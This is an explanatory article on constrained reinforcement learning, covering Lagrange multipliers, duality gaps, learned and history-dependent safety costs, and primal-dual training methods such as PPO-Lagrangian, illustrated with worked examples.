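# Lagrange Multipliers and Learned Safety Models in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

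## The problem: earning reward within a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that measures harm, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) lists electricity grids, communication networks, robotics and finance among the applications. A common technique multiplies the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight during training. When nobody can write a formula for the cost, a classifier trained on labelled examples of behaviour can estimate it.

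### Rewards, costs and limits

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a room to a goal, and a fragile carpet covers part of the floor. The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the positions of the robot and the box), a set of actions (the robot's moves), a rule for where each episode starts, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

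A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern work it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Many formulations multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. J_R(π) is the average return over the trajectories the policy might produce.

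Suppose the robot earns 20 for delivering the box and loses 1 for every move, waiting is free, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that the room offers three routes (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Route | Moves | Steps on the carpet | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Over one corner | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| All the way round | 14 | 0 | 6 |

An ordinary MDP solver picks the straight route. To protect the carpet, the designer adds a cost of 1 for each step on it with the box. Writing J_C(π) for the average total cost, and d for the cost limit, the problem becomes

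$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

An MDP with one or more such costs and limits is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this form and allows any number of costs, each with its own limit.

The limit applies to an average over trajectories, so a policy can exceed it in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others. With d = 1, the corner route meets the limit and returns 8. A policy that goes straight across with probability 1/3 and all the way round otherwise also averages one carpet step per episode, but it returns about 8.67. The best policy for this CMDP is therefore randomised, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, works through a two-state CMDP in which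 every deterministic policy does worse than the best randomised one. It adds that randomisation can be hard to justify to people who expect decisions to be explainable.

Limits on expected total cost remain the popular choice, but stricter ones exist. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes constraints that must hold at every step, such as a cap on a motor's torque when exceeding it once can wreck the hardware. Other variants cap the probability that an episode's total cost passes some threshold, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes.

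### Why a fixed penalty is hard to choose

Subtracting a fixed penalty p from the reward for each unit of cost, then training as usual, may not find the best policy within the limit. In the example, the three routes are then worth 14 − 3p, 8 − p and 6. For any p below 8/3, the straight route is best and the average cost is 3, three times the limit. For any p above 8/3, the long way round is best and the average cost is 0, which gives up return that the limit would have allowed. The corner route is never best. At exactly 8/3, the straight route, the long route and every random mixture of the two tie at 6, so the penalised reward does not distinguish the mixture that meets the limit from the others. The same tie arises whenever the best policy has to randomise, which is why *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* rejects the idea that knowing the correct penalty reduces a CMDP to an ordinary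 MDP.

The failure can occur without randomness. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no greater than some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty c·sin x replaces the limit, no value of c gives this solution. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, where the objective is worst.

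Setting the penalty too high can also stop the robot from learning the task, because it learns by trial and error. Early in training it moves almost at random, often steps onto the carpet and rarely reaches the goal. With a penalty of 50 per carpet step, nearly every attempt scores far worse than standing still, which scores 0, so the robot may learn to stand still. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the general problem. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything, and the designer cannot work out which penalty will give the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision.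 If the fine is fixed in advance, reckless driving may still be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Tessler and colleagues measured how badly a penalty transfers between tasks. They trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and compared several constant penalties. The table gives their results with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.1.

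| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, penalty 0.1 | Reward, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 32.8% | 16.5 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3364.1 | 13.6% | 823.5 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2610.7 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 28.5% | 1151.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2989.5 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1313.1 | 16.6% | 1012.2 |

A constant penalty weight of 0.1 keeps the Ant within the limit but reduces its reward by about a quarter. The same weight stops the HalfCheetah from running at all and leaves the Swimmer and the Humanoid over the limit. With an adjusted weight, the HalfCheetah earned 1547.1 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit, but the Walker2d earned 591.6, less than it did with the constant weight.

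A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a weaving path that extends beyond its lane. With a low penalty for leaving the lane, the typical sideways tracking error was 0.53 m, but only 1.8% of episodes were safe. With a high penalty, every episode was safe, but the error rose to 1.11 m. The extra error was avoidable, because the paper's proposed method, which corrects each action before the vehicle executes it, kept every episode safe with an error of 0.53 m. Using a multiplier to adjust the penalty during training did not solve the problem on this task, as only 30.0% of episodes were safe.

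Finding a suitable penalty can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to end training with half its parameters switched off. Finding a penalty that achieved this by bisection took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method needed one. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level is required.

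### Harm the designer left out

All of this assumes that somebody wrote down the cost. In the box-pushing example, the designer might easily have modelled the positions, the moves and the goal but overlooked the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) uses this case, in which the model omits the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the robot dirties the rug while doing its job correctly according to the model.

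*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects (NSEs) as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. Here, the term refers more narrowly to harm that the designer's model of the task left out. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. Another is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house.

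Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why such side effects are hard to list in advance: they are difficult to foresee, the place of deployment may differ from the place of testing, and some count as harm only because of a particular user's preferences. More careful engineering helps with the first two, but it won't produce a complete list.

The standard objection to constrained reinforcement learning as a safety method is that someone still has to specify the cost, and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjecture that a learned prohibition will transfer between tasks better than a learned goal, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Costs do seem learnable this way, but the constraint then limits a model's estimate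 of harm, which can be wrong, rather than harm itself.

### Harm that depends on history

The second complication is that harm may not add up step by step. Suppose the carpet springs back after one step with the box but tears after three. A cost of 1 per step cannot express this. Three trips over the corner put one step each on the carpet and do no damage. One straight crossing and two long detours put all three steps in a single trip, which tears it. Both patterns have the same average cost and satisfy the constraint with d = 1, but the second has a higher return, so it is the better solution to the CMDP above even though it tears the carpet in a third of episodes.

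A constraint is non-Markovian if it depends on the history of a trajectory and not only on the current state and action. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) tests one in a navigation task where a dirty zone lies between the start and the goal. Fewer than two time steps in the zone count as harmless, two or three as a mild side effect, and four or more as a severe one. In the paper's heating task, the limit applies to consecutive steps, so a server room may exceed 21°C for one step at a time but not for two in a row.

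One repair is to enlarge the state. Add a counter of carpet steps, and the harm becomes Markovian again. Low and colleagues object that a larger state space makes the main task harder to solve, and the designer would have to know beforehand what to count, which is exactly what is missing when the harm is a side effect. They attach the harm to the whole trajectory instead. Let C(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ contains the harm and 0 if it does not. The constraint becomes

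$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,C(\tau)\,] \le d ,$$

and since the average of a yes-or-no quantity is a probability, d is now the tolerable share of harmful episodes. In the carpet example d = 0 permits the corner route and rules out the straight one. It is still an average, so d = 0.05 tolerates harm in one episode out of twenty, however bad that episode is.

### Models, samples and gradients

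Some methods for solving these problems use a transition model, a function or distribution that gives the next state from the current state and action. Others use only samples of what happens when the agent acts. Tessler and colleagues work from samples alone, while Low and colleagues assume that the transition function and the reward are known. Even with a transition model, a designer may not know what is harmful. For example, the robot's designer may predict every position of the box correctly without knowing that the carpet is fragile.

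Both kinds of method usually improve a neural-network policy by following a gradient, the list of derivatives of the objective with respect to each parameter. A policy gradient is the gradient of the expected return. The sampling version runs the policy, records the trajectories, and adjusts the parameters to make actions more probable if high returns followed them and less probable if low returns did. This requires derivatives of the policy's action probabilities but not of the environment.

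Backpropagation computes derivatives in a neural network. The software records each operation between input and output in a computation graph, then applies the chain rule backwards through the graph, so that one backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every parameter. The graph can include more than one network, and it can also include the steps of the environment if they are differentiable operations.

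### From Altman's theory to learned safety models

The theory of CMDPs predates deep learning. Eitan Altman's 1999 book, the standard treatment, studies a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. The controller minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Altman showed how to turn this problem into a linear program, for which efficient solvers exist, and also developed a Lagrangian approach. Linear programming works when the model is known and there are few enough states to list, but neither is true for a robot with continuous joint angles.

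Learning algorithms with multipliers came later, and Tessler and colleagues cite examples from 2005 and 2012. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues brought constraints to neural-network policies with thousands of parameters, using a method that bounds how far each update can overshoot the limit. In 2018 Tessler and colleagues added an adjustable multiplier to existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2019 OpenAI was surprised to find that multiplier methods did better than the 2017 algorithm on Safety Gym. Kushwaha and colleagues now call the CMDP the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning.

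In most of this work, the designer supplies the cost, and the cost is Markovian. Low and colleagues dropped both assumptions in 2023. They trained a classifier on labelled trajectories and joined it to the MDP in a single computation graph, so that they could differentiate predicted harm with respect to the policy's parameters.

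## How a multiplier turns a limit into a price

Finding a penalty by trial and error takes many training runs, and in the carpet example even the correct penalty left the agent indifferent between policies that met the limit and policies that exceeded it. The theory of Lagrange multipliers explains both difficulties. It relates the correct penalty to the limit and gives conditions under which searching for the penalty recovers the best return the limit allows.

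### The Lagrangian and the dual function

For a policy π and a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The Lagrangian subtracts λ from the agent's expected return for each unit of expected cost above the limit d and adds λ for each unit below it. If λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost.

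The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) over all policies. For any λ ≥ 0, it is an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The best policy that meets the limit has a cost of at most d, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and D(λ) is at least as large as that Lagrangian. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. For each policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. With one constraint, the search is over a single number, however many parameters the policy has.

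The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the limit. When the gap is zero, strong duality holds, and the best policy π\* and the best multiplier λ\* (if there is one) form a saddle point: no policy has a higher Lagrangian at λ\*, and no nonnegative multiplier gives a lower one for π\*. This implies complementary slackness, λ\*(J_C(π\*) − d) = 0, so λ\* is zero if the best policy leaves part of the limit unused. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes λ\* as a shadow price, the rate at which the best return would improve if the designer relaxed the limit.

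### A worked example: fast and slow

Suppose a task has a single step and two actions. "Fast" earns 10 at cost 1, "slow" earns 4 at cost 0, and the limit is d = 0.3. A policy that chooses fast with probability p returns 4 + 6p on average and costs p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.3 and returns 5.8. The Lagrangian is

$$L = 4 + 6p - \lambda(p - 0.3) = 4 + 0.3\lambda + (6-\lambda)\,p .$$

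Below λ = 6, the last term is positive, so the maximum is at p = 1 and D(λ) = 10 − 0.7λ. Above λ = 6, the maximum is at p = 0 and D(λ) = 4 + 0.3λ. The two lines meet at λ = 6, where D = 5.8. This value is the minimum of the dual function and equals the best return, so the gap is zero.

The price of 6 is the return gained per unit of cost, since replacing slow with fast adds 6 to the return and 1 to the cost. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore raises the best return by 0.6, from 5.8 to 6.4. If the limit were 1.2, the agent could always choose fast. The dual function would then start at 10 and rise with λ, so the price that minimizes it would be zero.

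At λ = 6 the probability p drops out of the Lagrangian, so every mixture scores 5.8, including "always fast", whose cost is more than three times the limit. Slightly below 6 the agent always chooses fast, and slightly above 6 it always chooses slow, so no value of λ makes it prefer p = 0.3.

An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier during training can swing between the two actions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, using a two-action task that differs from fast and slow only in its units. They avoid the tie with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for randomness. If the bonus has weight w, the best policy at multiplier λ satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = (6 − λ)/w, which has exactly one solution. With w = 0.1, a multiplier of about 6.08 gives p = 0.3. Because the bonus rewards randomness itself, it can move the policy slightly away from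 the best one in larger tasks.

If the agent is not allowed to randomise, there is a duality gap again. The fast action breaks the limit, so the best permitted policy is the slow action, which returns 4. The dual function does not change, because for every value of the multiplier one of the two pure actions maximises the Lagrangian. Its minimum is still 5.8, so the gap is 1.8.

### Why the gap is zero when policies can randomise

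Each policy is a point on a graph, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Fast is the point (1, 10) and slow is (0, 4). Randomising between them gives every point on the segment that joins them. For a price λ, the highest line of slope λ that still touches the set of achievable points has height D(λ) at cost d.

If the achievable set is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points, some line touches its upper edge at cost d, and the lowest bound equals the best return. Without randomisation, the set has no point between fast and slow for the line to touch, and at cost 0.3 the line passes 1.8 above the best policy available. In the carpet example, the line through the straight route and the long way round has slope 8/3, and the corner route lies below it, so no penalty made the corner route best.

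Randomising obviously fills in the segment for a single step, but this is less obvious for many steps, because the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) nevertheless proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. The return is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ (an integral replaces the sum if the states are continuous). The total cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ.

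The proof then uses Vivek Borkar's 1988 result that the occupation measures of all policies form a convex set. This means that for any two policies and any mixing weight, there is a single policy whose return and cost are exactly the weighted averages of theirs. In each state, this policy weights the two originals by how often each visits that state, so simply averaging their action probabilities does not generally produce it. If policy A visits a corridor nine times as often as policy B, an equal mixture should behave like A in the corridor nine times out of ten.

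The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs and at least one strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is strictly below the limit. This last requirement, Slater's condition, keeps the optimal multiplier λ\* finite. Suppose some policy has return J′ and a cost below the limit by a margin m. Its Lagrangian at λ\* is J′ + λ\*m, which cannot exceed the best return J\*, so λ\* ≤ (J\* − J′)/m. In the example, the slow policy gives a bound of (5.8 − 4)/0.3 = 6, which happens to equal λ\*.

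This matters for safety because a designer may want to set the limit at zero. If the cost is never negative, no policy can then meet the limit with a margin. Suppose an agent picks a speed a between 0 and 1, earns √a, and incurs a cost of a. With d = 0, it has to stand still and earns nothing. For any λ of at least 1/2, the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it, so an algorithm searching for the best price would raise it forever. The difficulty comes from the continuous range of speeds. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality, and the existence of a best price, for a broad class of CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, where rewards and costs are averaged over time. The theorem requires only that some policy meet the limit. In the fast/slow task with d = 0, for example, any price of 6 or more is optimal.

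### What changes with a neural network

The theorem allows every randomised policy, but a neural network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues define a network as ε-universal if, for any policy, some setting of its parameters reproduces the action probabilities to within a total absolute difference of ε in every state. They show that the lowest point of the network's dual function is then at most

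$$\bigl(B_0 + \lambda_\varepsilon B\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

below the best return of an unrestricted policy. Here B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the best price for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the fraction equals 1, so the loss is at most one step's largest reward plus the price of one step's largest cost. This is small if an episode lasts hundreds of steps and the price is moderate.

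Paternain and colleagues concede that most real networks are not ε-universal for a small ε, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose speed is a continuous action in the fast/slow task, and the best policy drives at high speed 30% of the time and at low speed otherwise. A normal distribution cannot represent that policy because it has only one peak. A policy that used one would either choose middling speeds much of the time or settle near one extreme.

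Training also has to find the best policy, or nearly the best, for each value of the multiplier. In a simulated grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, Paternain and colleagues required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier value, and shrank more slowly when they took only one policy-gradient step per value. The gap grew when they made the policy coarser by having it treat groups of neighbouring cells as one state, and the coarsest policies did not learn the task.

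### When the right price does not give the right policy

A zero duality gap guarantees that the best multiplier gives the right value, but an agent trained with that multiplier may still not find the right policy, as the tie at λ = 6 showed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several steps. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

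We can replace the two requirements with bonuses of λ₁ and λ₂ for each step at the first and second sites, and give a reward of 1 for each step at the base. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can, which leaves too little for the two sites. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the bonuses don't help the agent choose one that meets both requirements. The duality gap is still zero, because the dual function there is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, the best achievable share of time at the base.

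Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed weighting of rewards solves this task. They expect such cases to be common, because the best policy for a constrained problem often has to randomise, and randomising always produces this kind of tie.

One solution is to save the policies that training produces at different multiplier values and choose among them at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) defines such a mixed policy, in which the agent draws one policy before its first action and follows it for the whole episode. For the fast/slow task, the agent would draw "always fast" with probability 0.3. Lu and colleagues object that the agent has to store every policy, and that the limit holds only on average across draws, so the policy it draws may break the limit badly.

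Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state augmentation, which makes the multiplier an extra input to the policy. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and teaches the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for each of them. The multiplier starts to move only when the agent is in use. After every few steps, the agent compares its recent average cost with the limit and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\bigr),$$

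where η is a step size. In a repeated fast/slow task, each fast choice raises the price by 0.7η and each slow choice lowers it by 0.3η. The price can hover around 6 only if the agent chooses fast three times in ten. Each choice is deterministic given the price, but the long-run average is the right mixture. The multiplier works as a memory of how far past costs have exceeded the limit.

They prove that, under this procedure, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one and the average reward falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step's cost can be from the limit. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that measurements of the averages are unbiased. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. Each of the 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The simulation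 had no separate reward to maximise, so it tested the constraints but not the loss of reward.

The guarantee is weak for an agent that will run only briefly, because the multiplier starts at zero in the published procedure. With η = 0.1, the repeated fast/slow agent would choose fast 86 times in a row before the multiplier passed 6. Starting the multiplier higher avoids this, but the designer then needs a rough idea of the right value in advance. The agent must also be able to measure its cost after deployment.

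Even so, the method has proved useful when agents share a limit. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson applied it to electricity users on a shared grid, where each agent agreed on a multiplier with its neighbours. The method scaled to thousands of agents. When the agents did not agree on a multiplier, they stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely.

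### An uncertain transition model

The theorem assumes one fixed transition function. A designer may know the transition probabilities only within a range and may want the limit to hold for the worst case in that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which this worst-case requirement creates a duality gap.

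The agent earns 1 for each step in state A. In state B it earns nothing but collects 1 unit towards a requirement. From A, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to B with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B the agent always returns to A, and the discount factor is 0.5. The worst-case probability is 0.75 for the reward, because the agent then spends more time away from A, and 0.25 for the requirement. Because the two worst-case totals come from different environments, no single occupation measure describes both, and the averaging argument fails.

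If the requirement is 0.1 discounted units, the paper's formulas give a best return of about 1.727 and a lowest dual value of about 1.755, a gap of less than 2% of the return. The paper's own illustration sets the requirement at 1, which no policy can meet because the maximum is 2/9, but the formulas show a gap for requirements that policies can meet. The example therefore proves that a gap can exist, but does not show that it is large in practice. Ma and colleagues add that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a related problem, in which the agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each round. Ma's group regards this as different from the usual problem, where the agent can randomise at every step.

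### Verdicts on whole trajectories

The zero-gap theorem covers costs that add up step by step. It does not apply directly when C(τ) is a single yes-or-no result for a whole trajectory, but a similar argument does. The argument below is derived from known results and is not a published theorem about learned safety models.

Let P_π(τ) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ. The share of harmful episodes is the sum of P_π(τ)C(τ) over all trajectories, and the expected return is the same sum with the return of τ in place of C(τ). Both are linear in P_π, however complicated the rule that determines C(τ). So the duality gap is zero if the achievable trajectory distributions form a convex set, returns are bounded, and some policy is strictly feasible. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) shows that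 the set is convex for a single decision maker who observes the state fully and remembers everything, but that convexity generally fails when later decisions are based on less information than earlier ones.

Memory matters because it lets the agent imitate a coin flip. Suppose a coin chooses policy π₁ with probability μ before the episode, and π₂ otherwise. An agent that sees the history h can reproduce the result without the coin by using

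$$\pi(a\mid h) = w(h)\,\pi_1(a\mid h) + \bigl(1-w(h)\bigr)\,\pi_2(a\mid h), \qquad w(h) = \frac{\mu P_1(h)}{\mu P_1(h) + (1-\mu)P_2(h)},$$

where P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities of that history under the two policies. The weight w(h) is the probability that the coin chose π₁, given what has happened so far. The resulting trajectories have exactly the same distribution as with the coin. An agent that sees only the current state cannot compute w(h).

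*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this can hurt performance. In the only state that matters, the agent can quit, which earns a reward of 4 and ends the episode, or continue, which earns 8 and keeps it in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, so continuing forever returns 80. Continuing even once counts as harm. The paper limits the expected peak cost to 0.4. The peak is 0.5 in a harmful episode and 0 otherwise, so harm may occur in at most 80% of episodes.

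An agent that sees only the state has to quit with the same probability at every step. To stay within the limit, that probability must be at least 0.2, and the best return is 180/7, or about 25.7. The minimum of the dual function is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, so the gap is about 39. An agent that remembers whether it has already acted can close this gap by quitting with probability 0.2 at the first step and never afterwards. It earns 64.8 with the same share of harmful episodes. The agent without memory earns less because it may still quit after the harm has happened, when quitting no longer prevents anything.

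If each step of continuing instead added 0.5 to an ordinary discounted cost, all the memoryless policies would lie on a straight line between quitting and continuing forever, and there would be no gap. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) states more generally that, for additive totals, randomised policies that see only the current state reach the same optimal trade-offs as policies that see the whole history, while deterministic policies may miss some.

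It is less clear how often the gap causes problems in practice. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a multiplier method to balance a pole on a moving cart under a peak-cost limit. The method exceeded the limit and earned less reward than their alternative, which updates the policy to reduce cost when it is over the limit and to increase reward otherwise. In a second task, with a simulated running robot, all the methods stayed within the limit during training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the gap from other differences between the algorithms.

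An agent rarely needs the complete history. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study agents that observe only part of the state, so the best policy may depend on everything observed so far. They treat a window of recent observations and actions as the state, which gives an ordinary CMDP with no duality gap if some policy is strictly feasible. The approximation error shrinks geometrically as the window grows, provided that old observations gradually stop affecting the agent's estimate of the current state. A verdict on a whole trajectory may still depend on old observations. If three steps tear the carpet, a step at the start counts as much as one at the end, and a short window can miss it. Adding the counter of carpet steps to the state would be enough here, if the designer knew to do so.

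## Adjusting the price during training

Searching for the best multiplier with the dual function would mean solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each value tried. Practical algorithms instead alternate between improving the policy slightly under the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier slightly. This is called primal-dual training, where the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable.

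### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average over the batch to estimate the return J_R and the cost J_C.
3. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on J_R − λJ_C.
4. Update the multiplier with step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is d − J_C, so the fourth step performs gradient descent on λ. With a limit of 25 and η of 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 if the batch averages 35 and falls by 0.1 if it averages 15. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

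Any policy-gradient algorithm can carry out the third step. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each new policy close to the one that collected the data, and the combination is PPO-Lagrangian. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for an open-source library, gives the code. For every recorded action, PPO needs an advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for reward, A_R, and another for cost, A_C. Let q be the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Leaving out a small optional bonus for randomness, the policy network minimises

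$$\frac{-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(qA_R,\ \mathrm{clip}(q)\,A_R\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[qA_C\bigr]}{1+\lambda}.$$

The clip function limits q to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so making a rewarding action more than 20% more likely in one round does not increase the objective further. Dividing by 1 + λ turns the two terms into a weighted average. At λ = 6, reward has a weight of 1/7 and cost a weight of 6/7. Without the division, a large λ would produce very large changes to the network and could destabilise learning.

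OmniSafe describes the multiplier update as coming after the policy updates, but its list of function calls puts it before them. In the listed order, the policy trains with a multiplier that already reflects the latest batch. Updating the multiplier after the policy would delay this effect by one round.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) lists typical settings. A run of 35 million steps has 1,750 rounds. Each round collects 20,000 steps and makes 20 passes over them to update the policy. The multiplier starts at 1 and has a step size of 0.035.

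### Why the price moves slowly

The slope of the dual function at λ depends on the cost of the best policy for λ. During training, the algorithm can measure only the cost of the current policy, which may still reflect an earlier value of λ. If λ changes slowly, the policy has time to adapt, and the measured cost gives a good estimate of the slope.

Convergence proofs use two step sizes that both shrink over time. The multiplier's shrinks faster, so the ratio of its step size to the policy's goes to zero. The multiplier is then nearly constant while the policy learns, and the policy has always nearly finished learning for the current multiplier. Tessler et al. and Paternain et al. both rely on a slowly changing multiplier.

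The drawback is that the policy may break the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out. Raising η shortens this period but can reduce the return. In the paper's test with a simulated four-legged robot that has to press buttons, a large step size kept the cost close to the limit, but the price jumped between its extremes from round to round and the final return was lower. OmniSafe also warns that the agent earns little reward if the starting price or step size is too high, and breaks the limit if either is too low.

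### Oscillation in the fast/slow example

In the fast/slow task, "fast" earns 10 at cost 1, "slow" earns 4 at cost 0, and the limit is 0.3. The best price is 6. Suppose the price λ starts at 5, η = 1, and the policy always takes the best action at the current price. Each fast round raises the price by 0.7, and each slow round lowers it by 0.3.

| Round | λ | Action | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
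| 1 | 5.0 | fast | 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.7 | fast | 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | slow | 0 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | slow | 0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | fast | 1 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | slow | 0 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 6.2 | slow | 0 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 5.9 | fast | 1 | 6.6 |

The price soon settles into a cycle of ten rounds, three fast and seven slow. Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.3 and the average return is 5.8, which is the best possible within the limit. But the policy in each round is either always fast or always slow, so the final policy either breaks the limit or gives up return, depending on when training stops. A smaller η narrows the swings in price, but the policy still switches between the two. Averaging the prices doesn't help either, because the average over a cycle is slightly above 6, where the agent always chooses slow.

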